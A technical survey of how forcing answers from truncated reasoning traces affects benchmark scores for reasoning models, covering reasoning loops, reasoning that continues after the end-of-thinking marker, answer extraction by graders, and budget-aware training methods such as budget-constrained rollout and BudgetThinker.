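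A second reader's score therefore measures both models together, in proportions that depend on the length of the trace. After a short trace, the reader's answer depends largely on its own knowledge. After a complete one, its answer nearly always matches the reasoning model's, as Jev's did in 99.1% of finished runs. This is fine for someone who wants cheap, accurate answers, but an evaluator measuring the reasoning model should have that model give the forced answer, or at least report how the reader scores when it isn't shown the trace.

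### Code and reasoning loops

For code, the main evidence comes from *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, which covers seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six benchmark settings. Two of the settings ask for a short answer about a piece of code instead of a program. Each model wrote one response per task and had 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

| Setting | Tasks | What the model has to write |
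|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 542 | a short function |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | practical Python code that uses libraries |
| LiveCodeBench | 342 | a solution to a programming-contest problem |
| CodeContests | 165 | a solution to a programming-contest problem |
| CRUXEval, input | 800 | an input that would produce a given output |
| CRUXEval, output | 800 | the output for a given input |

Most models rarely ran out of tokens on EvalPlus. But on some of the harder settings, several models ran out before finishing their reasoning on more than half of the tasks. Program length can't be the only cause, because three of the models also ran out often on the CRUXEval input questions, where the answer is short. Larger models ran out less often, and within the Qwen3 family the share of truncated responses fell sharply from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters.

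Of the traces that used up the token cap, 94% had fallen into a loop. The rate was 62% for OLMo3-7B and between 85% and 100% for the other models. The detector was strict, counting a trace as looping only if it ended in a repeated stretch of at least 2,000 characters with at least three full cycles. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer, 99% contained no loop.

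A model that has started looping is therefore unlikely to stop on its own, and a larger token limit would mostly produce more repetition. A forced stop can help because it ends the loop and lets the model answer from what it worked out before the loop began. The exact rates may not apply to other setups, because these models always chose the most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition.

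### What a forced program needs

Ruling out some options improves a model's odds on a multiple-choice question, but a half-designed algorithm scores zero because it fails the tests for the cases it doesn't handle.

As with written solutions in mathematics, the model can finish the design while it writes the program, so the answer reserve has to cover both. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* doesn't report program lengths separately, but Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,900 tokens per task with reasoning switched off. The short-answer CRUXEval tasks probably lower that average, though a few runaway responses may have raised it. Reserves of about 1,000 tokens, which two of the earlier experiments used for code, could cut off a fair number of programs unless the closing text leads straight into the code. The forced runs in this study had far more tokens for the answer.

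CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model trained for programming, gained the most. With a moderate limit, the share of tasks it solved rose by almost 20 percentage points over ordinary reasoning, and its average output fell from about 20,000 tokens to 13,000. It had many missing answers to recover, since it ran out of tokens on more than 45% of tasks even with the most effective of several prompts meant to change how it reasoned. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also beat their ordinary scores at suitable limits. The two larger Qwen models, which seldom ran out of tokens, matched or slightly beat theirs.

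The 20-point gain is probably a slightly optimistic forecast, because the best limit for each model was chosen after seeing the results. Some of the gain must also come from short answers that needed only a small reserve, rather than from programs. The score averages six settings, two of which are CRUXEval, and CodeReason-7B was one of the models that often ran out of tokens on the CRUXEval input questions.

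The best token limit depended on the task as well as the model. On the CRUXEval questions, the Qwen models got most of the benefit of reasoning from the first few thousand tokens. On the harder programming tasks, the two larger Qwen models and both NVIDIA models generally kept improving with longer limits. Reasoning helped a lot on those tasks when the model could finish it. Qwen3-32B solved 25 percentage points more of LiveCodeBench and 30 points more of CodeContests with reasoning than without.

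OpenReason-7B, NVIDIA's general reasoning model, had its best average score with no reasoning trace at all. It ran out of tokens on 27.7% of even the simple EvalPlus tasks, and every prompt meant to steer its reasoning made it run out more often. But it was among the models that did better with longer limits on the harder programming tasks, so its average doesn't show how its results differed between kinds of task. With the trace closed at the start, it also had all 32,000 tokens for its answer and could work through the problem there before writing the code.

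## When the forced answer fails

A model may keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker closes its trace partway through, because the marker is just another token in its input.

### Reasoning that continues after the marker

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, call it spurious termination when a model keeps reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker. They detect it by searching the answer for a second marker, which shouldn't appear if the model has really switched to answering.

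The experiments covered four models and five benchmarks, including the 40 competition problems of AMC 2023. They used two methods for stopping a trace. The confidence test of Yang and colleagues ends the reasoning when a trial answer has a high enough probability. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer every 256 tokens and ends the reasoning once three in a row agree. If a trace reached 60% of the total budget (80% for Qwen3-14B), the software closed it there, as it would with an answer reserve.

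The table gives the percentage of all responses that contained a second marker when the confidence test was in use.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 3.3 | 19.8 | 22.5 | 26.7 | 9.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 9.6 | 40.4 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 12.1 |

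A second marker never appeared when a model closed its own trace, so the rates among interrupted responses are higher than these. For traces that ran into the fixed limit, the average rate ranged from 0% for Qwen3-14B to 17% for QwQ-32B, but few traces reached it. Size alone can't explain the differences, because the two 14-billion-parameter models have very different rates. Koh and colleagues suspect that training also matters.

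The problem was more common with earlier stops. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B rarely wrote a second marker when the stop removed less than a fifth of its trace, but it wrote one about 40% of the time when the stop removed more than nine-tenths.

The text before the second marker looks like the missing reasoning. R1-Distill-14B's affected AIME responses had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second marker, and 463 tokens and no "Wait" after it. Affected answers were therefore much longer than the others. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B's affected answers had a median of 1,187 tokens, compared with 223 for its other answers. For QwQ-32B, the medians were 2,451 and 278.

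A short reserve would cut off many of these answers. Spurious termination affected 99 of R1-Distill-14B's 500 MATH responses. In those 99, the median number of tokens before the second marker was 836, and the first boxed answer usually came just before that marker. With a reserve of 512 tokens, at least half of them would probably have stopped without a boxed answer. The model eventually got 92% of the 99 right, so a strict grader would have lowered its score by roughly 9 points.

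Even a large reserve doesn't guarantee an answer. Across the five benchmarks, 219 of R1-Distill-14B's answers contained "Wait", and 41 of them used up the whole reserve without a second marker. The detection method misses these cases, so it understates how often the model keeps reasoning.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found the same behaviour in other models and named it reasoning leakage. When models were stopped early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, their answers were sometimes ten times as long as in uninterrupted runs. When the answer was a program, the reasoning moved into the code comments. One program has dozens of lines of comments in which the model tries out conditions for a road-network problem, finds that they fail and starts again. Waiting for the end of a paragraph before stopping Qwen3-8B made no real difference.

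### Strengthening the marker

Koh and colleagues suspected that models were paying too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score *s*, and the token's weight is proportional to e^*s*. Koh and colleagues added a constant α to the marker's score throughout the answer, which multiplies its weight relative to every other token by e^α. With α = 4, that factor is about 55, so a marker that would have had 1% of the attention gets about 36%.

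For R1-Distill-14B with the confidence test, this reduced the average rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Boosting the token just before the marker had the opposite effect, so the improvement depends on the marker itself. QwQ-32B's rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also wrote a second marker in 60% of responses that began with an empty trace, which suggests the behavior comes from training.

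On the 99 MATH problems where the boost cut its extra reasoning short, R1-Distill-14B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the other 401 rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the loss doesn't show in the overall average. The extra reasoning had evidently been producing right answers, which a generous reserve would have kept.

Boosting attention also requires changes to the inference software. Inserting the marker twice is easier and lowered the rate to 4.4% with no change in accuracy. Forbidding the model to write a second marker increased the average answer length to 2,189 tokens and reduced accuracy to 69.4%, because the model kept reasoning without a way to end it.

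### Can unfinished reasoning be worse than none?

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when limited to half its usual reasoning tokens and 53% with no reasoning. At a 30% limit, it scored 7% with reasoning and 47% without. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning at a 10% limit and 67% without. Grok 4.1 did far better, scoring 83% at the 10% limit and 97% at the 70% limit. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads some models.

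Their method doesn't establish that. They measured each model's token use in each condition without a limit, then capped the output at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. The paper mentions models being "forced to produce an answer", but it describes no step that closes an unfinished trace or asks for an answer. If there was no such step, many responses under the 50% cap would have contained no answer, and the 17% may be just the share that finished in time and were right.

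A plain cutoff can produce a gap this large. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 200 GSM8K problems with a cap of 256 tokens. The model scored 89.0% in non-thinking mode and 22.0% in thinking mode, where only 2% of responses finished.

The 53% is also hard to interpret. The two conditions had different numbers of tokens because the cap in the no-reasoning condition was a percentage of that condition's own token count. The no-reasoning condition also used a prompt telling the model to output only the answer, and such prompts often fail to prevent reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with thinking switched off. When they told five models to give only the answer, the models complied only about 40% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points. DeepSeek-V3.2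 may likewise have worked through some of the AIME problems in its answers.

Su and colleagues don't state how many problems they used to test the token limits. According to their appendix, the problems came from AIME, and the percentages fit a set of 30, which would mean 5 and 16 correct answers. A gap of 11 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a reasoning model under a tight cap can do worse than the same model told to answer directly. It doesn't show whether the unfinished reasoning led the model to a wrong answer or the cap cut off its answer. Grok's resilience is also unexplained, though its token limit may not have covered all of its hidden reasoning.

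A fair test forces an answer with and without the partial trace, using the same token limit for the answer. Carlon and colleagues did this on science questions, and partial traces raised average accuracy. Wu and colleagues stopped traces at five points between 10% and 90% of their full length, and accuracy generally rose the later they stopped. On AIME, the effect depended on the length of the full trace. For three of the models, stopping early lowered accuracy almost not at all on problems with the shortest traces, but by a lot on those with medium traces. On problems with the longest traces, accuracy was low even without stopping early.

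Gaps in the reasoning aren't necessarily harmful either. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) deleted sentences at random from gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and then forced an answer. The model kept 78% to 90% of its full-trace accuracy when half or more of the trace was deleted. But all of these traces had finished, so some of the remaining sentences may have stated the answer.

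Ballon and colleagues' science results showed that reasoning misleads models on some questions, but those losses were smaller than the average gain. Qwen3-8B did better on a GSM8K test in non-thinking mode than with forced answers, but this is not a clear exception because non-thinking mode wrote out a solution, while the forced answers were very short.

### Right answers that the grader misreads

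A model can give the right answer in a form the grader doesn't recognise. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects scores in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, using several extraction methods on five reasoning models. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models, in percent.

| How the grader finds the answer | Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | R1-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | R1-Llama-8B, GSM8K |
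|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed phrase, such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| A looser pattern from the same test software | 47.2 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 69.2 |
| A format that the prompt asks for | 52.6 | 93.5 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| A wider range of phrases | 68.4 | 89.6 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Asking the model again | 77.0 | 95.0 | 43.6 | 76.0 |

The models' rankings also changed. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B came first with the fixed phrase, Qwen3-14B with the wider range of phrases, and Qwen3-32B when the models were asked again.

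Jo and colleagues ask the model again by giving it the question, its whole earlier output and the word "Answer:", with thinking switched off. On multiple-choice questions, they take the most probable option. This amounts to forcing an answer for every response, including those that finished.

Comparing scores from this method with scores from an extraction rule can exaggerate the benefit of forcing. On MMLU, asking again raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1%, its best with any rule, to 87.1%. Only 2.8% of its responses had unfinished reasoning, and 37.1% of those were already scored as correct under the rule, so better answers to them could add at most 1.8 points. The other 3.2 points or more must have come from finished responses, which don't use the reserve. To measure the effect of a reserve alone, an evaluator has to read the answers the same way with and without it.

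Answers are particularly hard to extract from unfinished traces with rules. The best rule for R1-Qwen3-8B found no answer in 55.3% of unfinished traces. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule took the last standalone capital letter. It returned a result for nearly every unfinished trace, but 53.6% of those results were wrong.

Extracting the answer from an output takes little ability. When Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, extracted the answers from Qwen3-32B's outputs, the MMLU score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3-32B extracted them itself. For R1-Llama-8B's outputs, however, the score varied from 67.5% to 72.5% depending on which model extracted the answers.

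An output can also contain two different answers. Wu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-1.7B early on a problem about three people's ages and made it begin its answer with a box. It put 12 in the box, then explained the solution step by step and put the right answer, 24, in a second box. A grader that reads the last box, as Koh and colleagues' does, would mark this correct, but one that reads the first would mark it wrong. A reserve of 16 tokens would run out before the second box, leaving only the 12 to grade.

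### Different closing texts on the same traces

Few experiments compare closing texts on identical unfinished traces. The most detailed comparison, by Koh and colleagues, uses R1-Distill-14B's traces from the confidence test. Its figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Closing text | Accuracy | Responses with a second marker | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
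| Marker twice | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| Sentence announcing the final answer, then marker | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| Marker, then the start of a box | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| Marker, "Final Answer", then the start of a box | 73.6% | 5.2% | 118 |

The wording changed the length of the answer by a factor of ten but average accuracy by only 1.3 points. Differences on single benchmarks were larger. Starting a box raised the GPQA Diamond score from 53.0% to 57.1% (eight more correct answers), while "Final Answer" and a box lowered the AIME score from 50.0% to 43.3% (two fewer). The sentence before the marker almost eliminated spurious termination without changing the attention mechanism.

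Wording may affect these traces unusually little, because the confidence test usually stops a model after it has settled on an answer. Wu and colleagues stopped traces at fixed fractions of their length, whether or not the model had an answer. On mathematics problems, adding the start of a box made answers shorter and less accurate than adding the marker alone, which let the model keep working. On programming problems, the difference was small because the model could still reason in comments.

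Once the reasoning is complete, the wording of the phrase that prompts the final answer hardly matters. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* compared four phrases that introduce a boxed answer, using finished traces from six models on 25 questions per benchmark. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 67.3% to 68.7%, a difference of two answers in 150, and accuracy on a set of logic puzzles was the same for all four phrases. Jo and colleagues mention that small changes to the word "Answer:" had no significant effect, but give no figures.

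Asking a model to answer quickly is riskier than closing its reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues inserted a request for a quick answer and left the trace open. When the request came 30% of the way through an AIME trace, gpt-oss-20b stopped reasoning almost immediately in 30.5% of cases, compared with 4.6% when it came 90% of the way through. Stopping early like this lowered accuracy by up to 30% on harder tasks.

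In one case, the model had to find the probability that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it repeated the correct counts but wrote the result as 1/105, and its final answer was 106 instead of 116.

Wording also affects the no-reasoning scores that evaluators use as a baseline. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tried four wordings of a request for a bare answer on 29 models. On GSM8K, requested answers were on average 6.8 to 17.8 points more accurate than forced ones, depending on the wording, probably because some models wrote out working anyway. Changing the wording reversed which model in a pair gained more from reasoning in 13.2% of pairs when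 the baseline was a requested answer, and in 1.3% when it was a forced one.

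## Training models to answer from unfinished reasoning

In ordinary training, a reasoning model writes an answer only after it has ended its own reasoning. The reasoning usually contains a conclusion by then, and the answer mostly restates it. After a forced stop, the reasoning may contain half a calculation or two conflicting results. The model has to pick the more likely result or finish the work in the answer, and it may not have been trained to do either.

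Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, doesn't usually give models practice at answering from unfinished reasoning. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier training methods count a response as a failure if its reasoning exceeds the limit. The model doesn't get to answer in those cases, so it can't be rewarded for answering well from an unfinished trace.

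The effect is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. The model writes several responses to each question, and the software compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight hit the token cap and score zero, the rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. Forcing answers can make the rewards differ again, and it also lets training improve the forced answers themselves.

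Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by cutting each reasoning trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the model wrote four answers of up to 128 tokens. In the simplest version, the reward is the average accuracy across the cuts, so a trace that leads to right answers from 4,000 tokens onwards scores 0.75, and one that leads to them only at 8,000 scores 0.25. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) adds a bonus when extra reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a penalty when it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

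A reward like this improves both the reasoning and the answering. To separate the two effects, Qi and colleagues also trained a version to answer at all four cuts while still rewarding its reasoning only at 8,000 tokens. It clearly beat ordinary GRPO on average accuracy over the four budgets, so training the model to answer from unfinished reasoning helps by itself.

### Budget-constrained rollout

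Xu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B by applying their c = t + s rule to every rollout, meaning every response the model generated during training. They set both t and s to 1,000 tokens.

1. The model responds to a mathematics problem within these limits, which the prompt doesn't mention. If the trace is still open after 1,000 tokens, the software closes it with a bare marker.
2. The software checks the result and assigns a reward.
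3. GRPO compares the responses to the same problem and updates the model.

They ran 200 of these training steps, during which accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 7% to 20%. The reward levelled off after roughly 150 steps. L1, a method that trains models to follow a length given in the prompt, needed 700 to 820 steps with responses of up to 4,000 tokens.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting model E1-Math-1.5B. To find out what had improved, they had one model write the reasoning and the other write the solution. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024 for four reasoning limits, each with 1,000 tokens for the solution.

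| Reasoning by | Solution by | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| E1 | Original | 3.5 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| Original | E1 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| E1 | E1 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 27.9 |

At a limit of 1,000 tokens, training raised accuracy by 12.7 points. Changing only which model writes the solution gives 9.4 of those points, without any improvement in the reasoning before the marker. At 2,000 tokens, the reasoning and the solution matter almost equally. Better reasoning alone adds 8.1 points and a better solution alone adds 9.4, but these gains overlap, and together they add only 12.3.

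E1's better solutions may come from having learned to finish the calculation after the marker, where it has 1,000 tokens for the solution, rather than from being better at identifying the most likely answer in an unfinished trace. Being able to finish the calculation would help little with a reserve of 16 tokens.

The training also helped at token limits that were not used in training. Xu and colleagues also tried training limits of 500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, but 1,000 worked best. A second round of training at 3,000 tokens lowered accuracy slightly at every limit in the table, including 3,000, where it fell from 27.9% to 26.7%.

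Without a tight token budget, E1 scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% for the original model, and used about a third fewer tokens. An evaluator would therefore rank E1 above the original at tight budgets but below it at generous ones.

### The code model

Xu and colleagues also trained DeepCoder-14B, a programming model, to produce E1-Code-14B. DeepCoder scored under 10% on LiveCodeBench when its total budget was below 4,000 tokens, even with a separate allowance for the program. E1-Code scored 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the program.

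| Model and budget (reasoning + answer) | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1-Code, 1,000 + 1,000 | 37.3% | 1457 | 88.3% | 17.9% |
| E1-Code, 2,000 + 1,000 | 41.6% | 1604 | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| E1-Code, 3,000 + 1,000 | 44.1% | 1711 | 90.8% | 35.4% |
| E1-Code, 4,000 + 1,000 | 47.0% | 1771 | 92.0% | 41.9% |
| E1-Code, no tight limit | 58.4% | 1987 | 91.4% | 70.6% |
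| DeepCoder, no tight limit | 58.1% | 1945 | 90.8% | 71.7% |

Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates its competitors. HumanEval+ is a benchmark that consists of writing short functions. E1-Code lost only about three points on it at the tightest budget, presumably because short functions need little planning.

Without a tight token limit, the two models score practically the same on LiveCodeBench, although E1-Code used an average of 11,145 tokens and DeepCoder 17,815. With a 2,000-token limit, their scores are more than 27 points apart. Training on code alone barely changed the AIME score at full length, and E1-Code could still answer some AIME problems from short reasoning traces.

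Unlike DeepCoder, several models without this training gained from a bare marker in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, but they had far more tokens left for the program. DeepCoder may have failed partly because 1,000 tokens were too few for the way it normally answers. If so, a larger reserve would have closed some of the gap.

### What a fixed training budget costs

Most reinforcement learning caps the number of tokens in a response but doesn't force an answer when the response reaches the cap. In a November 2026 study of how such a cap affects a model, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and gave zero reward to responses that reached it without an answer. This teaches the model to finish early, unlike budget-constrained rollout, which teaches it to answer after an interruption.

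They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without a forced answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA Diamond.

| Reasoning limit | AIME, original | AIME, original forced | AIME, trained | GPQA, original | GPQA, original forced | GPQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 35.9 | 4.0 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
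| 8,192 | 5.6 | 21.7 | 44.3 | 31.3 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| 16,384 | 34.4 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 69.5 | 75.8 | 69.2 |
| 32,768 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| 65,536 | not available | 79.4 | 48.2 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 69.2 |

The original model had 120 extra tokens beyond each reasoning limit on AIME and 16 on GPQA, whether or not its answer was forced. The trained model had to fit its whole response within the limit. At 4,096 tokens, about 22% of its AIME responses and 5% of its GPQA responses were unfinished, so forcing answers might have raised its scores a little too.

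On GPQA Diamond at the tightest limit, the trained model leads the original by 63 points without forcing and by 7 points with it, so most of its apparent advantage came from finishing on time. Guessing can't explain how much forcing raises the original's score, because blind guesses on its unfinished responses would have brought that score to only about 28%. On AIME, forcing reduces the trained model's lead from 35 points to 26, so the training did much more there than prevent missing answers.

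With a forced answer, the original model overtakes the trained model as the token budget grows, between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens on GPQA and between 16,384 and 32,768 on AIME. The slight loss from forcing on GPQA at 32,768 tokens is probably chance, since only three of 594 ordinary responses were unfinished at that budget.

On LiveCodeBench, forcing also raised the original model's score from 5.3% to 19.8% at the smallest token limit and from 44.4% to 54.3% at the largest, where 45% of ordinary responses were still unfinished. The trained model scored 31.1% and 35.4% at those limits. Forcing had mixed results on two other small models at the 4,096-token limit. It raised Nemotron-3-Nano-4B's score from 28.0% to 49.8% on GPQA but lowered it from 42.2% to 39.4% on AIME. It also lowered Gemma4-E2B's GPQA score by 3 points.

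Zavidnyi and colleagues call the plateau in the trained model's scores "budget internalization". With 65,536 tokens available, the model used an average of only about 5,000 per AIME problem, compared with 27,300 for the original model. Extending its reasoning with "Wait" up to four times added about 2,600 tokens but did not improve its AIME accuracy. Besides stopping too soon, the model had evidently lost some of its ability to use longer reasoning.

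They varied the training to find the cause. The next table gives AIME accuracy at two token limits, measured without forced answers. The reinforcement-learning runs used a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The fine-tuning runs trained the model to imitate selected traces of its own correct work, each at most about 4,000 tokens long.

| Training | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
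| Reinforcement learning, zero reward at the cap | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, forced answer at the cap | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuning on traces that ended naturally | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on traces with a forced stop | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Forcing an answer of up to 120 tokens when a response was truncated during training almost eliminated the drop in score at the large token limit, probably because a long trace could still earn a reward. It also eliminated the gain at 8,192 tokens. The low score at 8,192 tokens is weak evidence of how well the model answers from unfinished reasoning, because the test didn't force answers and a response without one scored zero.

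The result also differs from Xu and colleagues' finding that models reasoned more briefly after training with forced answers. Their 1,000-token limit was much tighter, so training may have more strongly rewarded reaching useful results early. The models and answer lengths differed too, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Fine-tuning on forced stops lowered scores the most. To make the training examples, the software cut long traces at 4,096 tokens and kept the ones that led to a right answer. The model trained on these unfinished traces lost 38 points at the largest token limit. Training on equally short traces that had ended naturally caused no such loss.

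A larger training cap also limits the damage. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token cap substantially lowered performance on complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token cap improved it with only moderately longer responses.

Zavidnyi and colleagues saw the drop at large budgets in all 18 of their main training runs, which covered three models. All three models were small, with four to five billion active parameters, and the researchers ran most of the variations only once. The effect may be weaker or stronger in larger models.

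### Telling the model how much budget remains

A model that is told how much of its budget is left may finish before the software has to force an answer. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) states the budget in the prompt and inserts special control tokens at every eighth of it. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the model gets an update every 500. The number of updates is the same for every budget, so the model has only eight signals to learn.

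Training began with fine-tuning on 41,000 solved problems. Each had a budget equal to the length of its solution rounded up to a multiple of 50, so the examples ended on time. Reinforcement learning followed, with 70% of the reward for a right answer, 15% for the format and 15% for the length. For a response of length *L* and a budget of *B*, the length score is:

1 − γ × ((B − L) / B)², with a minimum of zero

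The factor γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for those that exceed it. A response that uses half the budget therefore has a length score of 0.75, and one that exceeds the budget by a quarter scores 0. Training began with budgets of 6,000 tokens, moved down to 2,000, and ended with a mixture.

When any model ran out of tokens in the tests, the evaluation closed its reasoning trace, added the words "Final Answer" and allowed 50 more tokens. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, BudgetThinker averaged 4.2 points more than the original models and 5.7 more than ThinkPrune, which trains for shorter reasoning without control tokens. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of BudgetThinker scored 16.3% at 2,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for the original model, and both scored 28.9% at 10,000.

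A reserve can mask a large difference in finishing rates between stages of training. The small model finished 47.0% of its MATH-500 responses within 2,000 tokens after the first stage and 79.8% after the last. Its accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 81.6%, because the software forced answers from the unfinished responses. Without a reserve, a grader that marked unfinished responses wrong could have given the first version at most 47.0%.

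The repeated updates seem to matter. A version trained without control tokens did worse, as did versions that inserted one every 50 or 250 tokens regardless of the budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried a single notice at the start of the trace. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a notice of a 4,000-token budget, then tested it with a much larger cap. The notice shortened its average AIME response from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

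### Which model a reserve favours

When two models are tested with the same reserve, the one trained to answer from interrupted reasoning has an advantage that may not come from better reasoning. The clearest example is LiveCodeBench, where DeepCoder and E1-Code score equally at full length, but an evaluator who saw only their 2,000-token scores might conclude that E1-Code was much better at programming.

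E1 learned to write solutions of up to 1,000 tokens after a bare marker, while Qi and colleagues' models learned to give answers of up to 128 tokens after "Final Answer". A reserve that matches one of these settings would probably favour the model trained with it.

An unsuitable reserve can also make the benefit of training look larger than it is. DeepScaleR, the original model in the E1 experiment, is a further-trained version of the small DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues tested. It is stronger than that model at full length, but after 2,000 reasoning tokens on AIME 2024, it scored 12.5% with a bare marker and 1,000 more tokens, while the DeepSeek model scored 14.8% with a "Final Answer" prompt and 50 more tokens. The experiments weren't identical, but a different closing text might have given DeepScaleR part of the gain that Xu and colleagues obtained by training.

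Leaving out the reserve biases benchmark results towards models that have learned to finish early, as both Brown and colleagues' early-stopping version of Qwen3-4B and the 63-point lead on GPQA Diamond show.

An evaluator can test whether the trained model scores higher because it is familiar with the procedure by having one model write the answers for both models' traces, as Xu and colleagues did. If most of the gap disappears, the models differ mainly in how they answer after the stop. That is still a good reason to prefer the trained model for use under the same cap and reserve.

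## What a forced score says about capability

Forcing answers can change which of two models scores higher. Brown and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-4B with a version trained to stop earlier on MATH-500. The version trained to stop earlier scored 0.49 points higher in natural accuracy but 0.50 points lower in forced accuracy, because forcing answers at the 16,384-token cap added only 0.35 points to its score, compared with 1.34 for the original. The 95% interval for the difference in forced accuracy between the versions runs from −1.27 to +0.27 points, so they may well solve the same number of problems.

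*ThinkBit* reports a larger gap between two compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the paper's own 0.52 GB version and a published 0.78 GB file. The table gives their MATH-500 accuracy in percent, first with an answer forced after a set number of thinking tokens and then without forcing.

| Thinking tokens | 0.52 GB version | 0.78 GB version | Uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, forced | 40.6 | 41.4 | 74.2 |
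| 2,000, forced | 42.0 | 41.8 | 77.0 |
| 4,000, forced | 43.4 | 43.2 | 82.4 |
| 8,000, forced | 42.6 | 40.4 | 86.0 |
| 16,000, forced | 41.0 | 41.4 | 90.0 |
| 32,000, not forced | 39.0 | 27.8 | 90.2 |

Without forcing, the smaller version leads by 11.2 points, or 56 problems. With forcing, the two are never more than 2.2 points apart, and each leads at some budgets. The smaller version therefore led because it finished more of its traces. The size of the lead also depends on how the evaluator samples responses. When *ThinkBit* drew four random responses per problem without forcing, the lead was only 4.8 points (46.7% to 41.9%). The runs in the table probably always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops.

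An evaluator who uses a score to judge what a model can do makes several assumptions. The first two are that a missing answer means the model hadn't found a solution and that a right answer means it worked the problem out. The evaluator also assumes that performance under the token cap resembles performance with more room and, in a comparison, that the cap affects both sides in the same way. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and forcing an answer helps with some more than others.

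### Missing answers and missing solutions

Zeng and colleagues print a trace in which the model had solved the problem, but the token cap hid this. The task, from AIME 2025, is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so every solution has the form (3k, 4k) or (−2m, 3m). In this range, 51 pairs have the first form and 67 have the second. Only (0, 0) has both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

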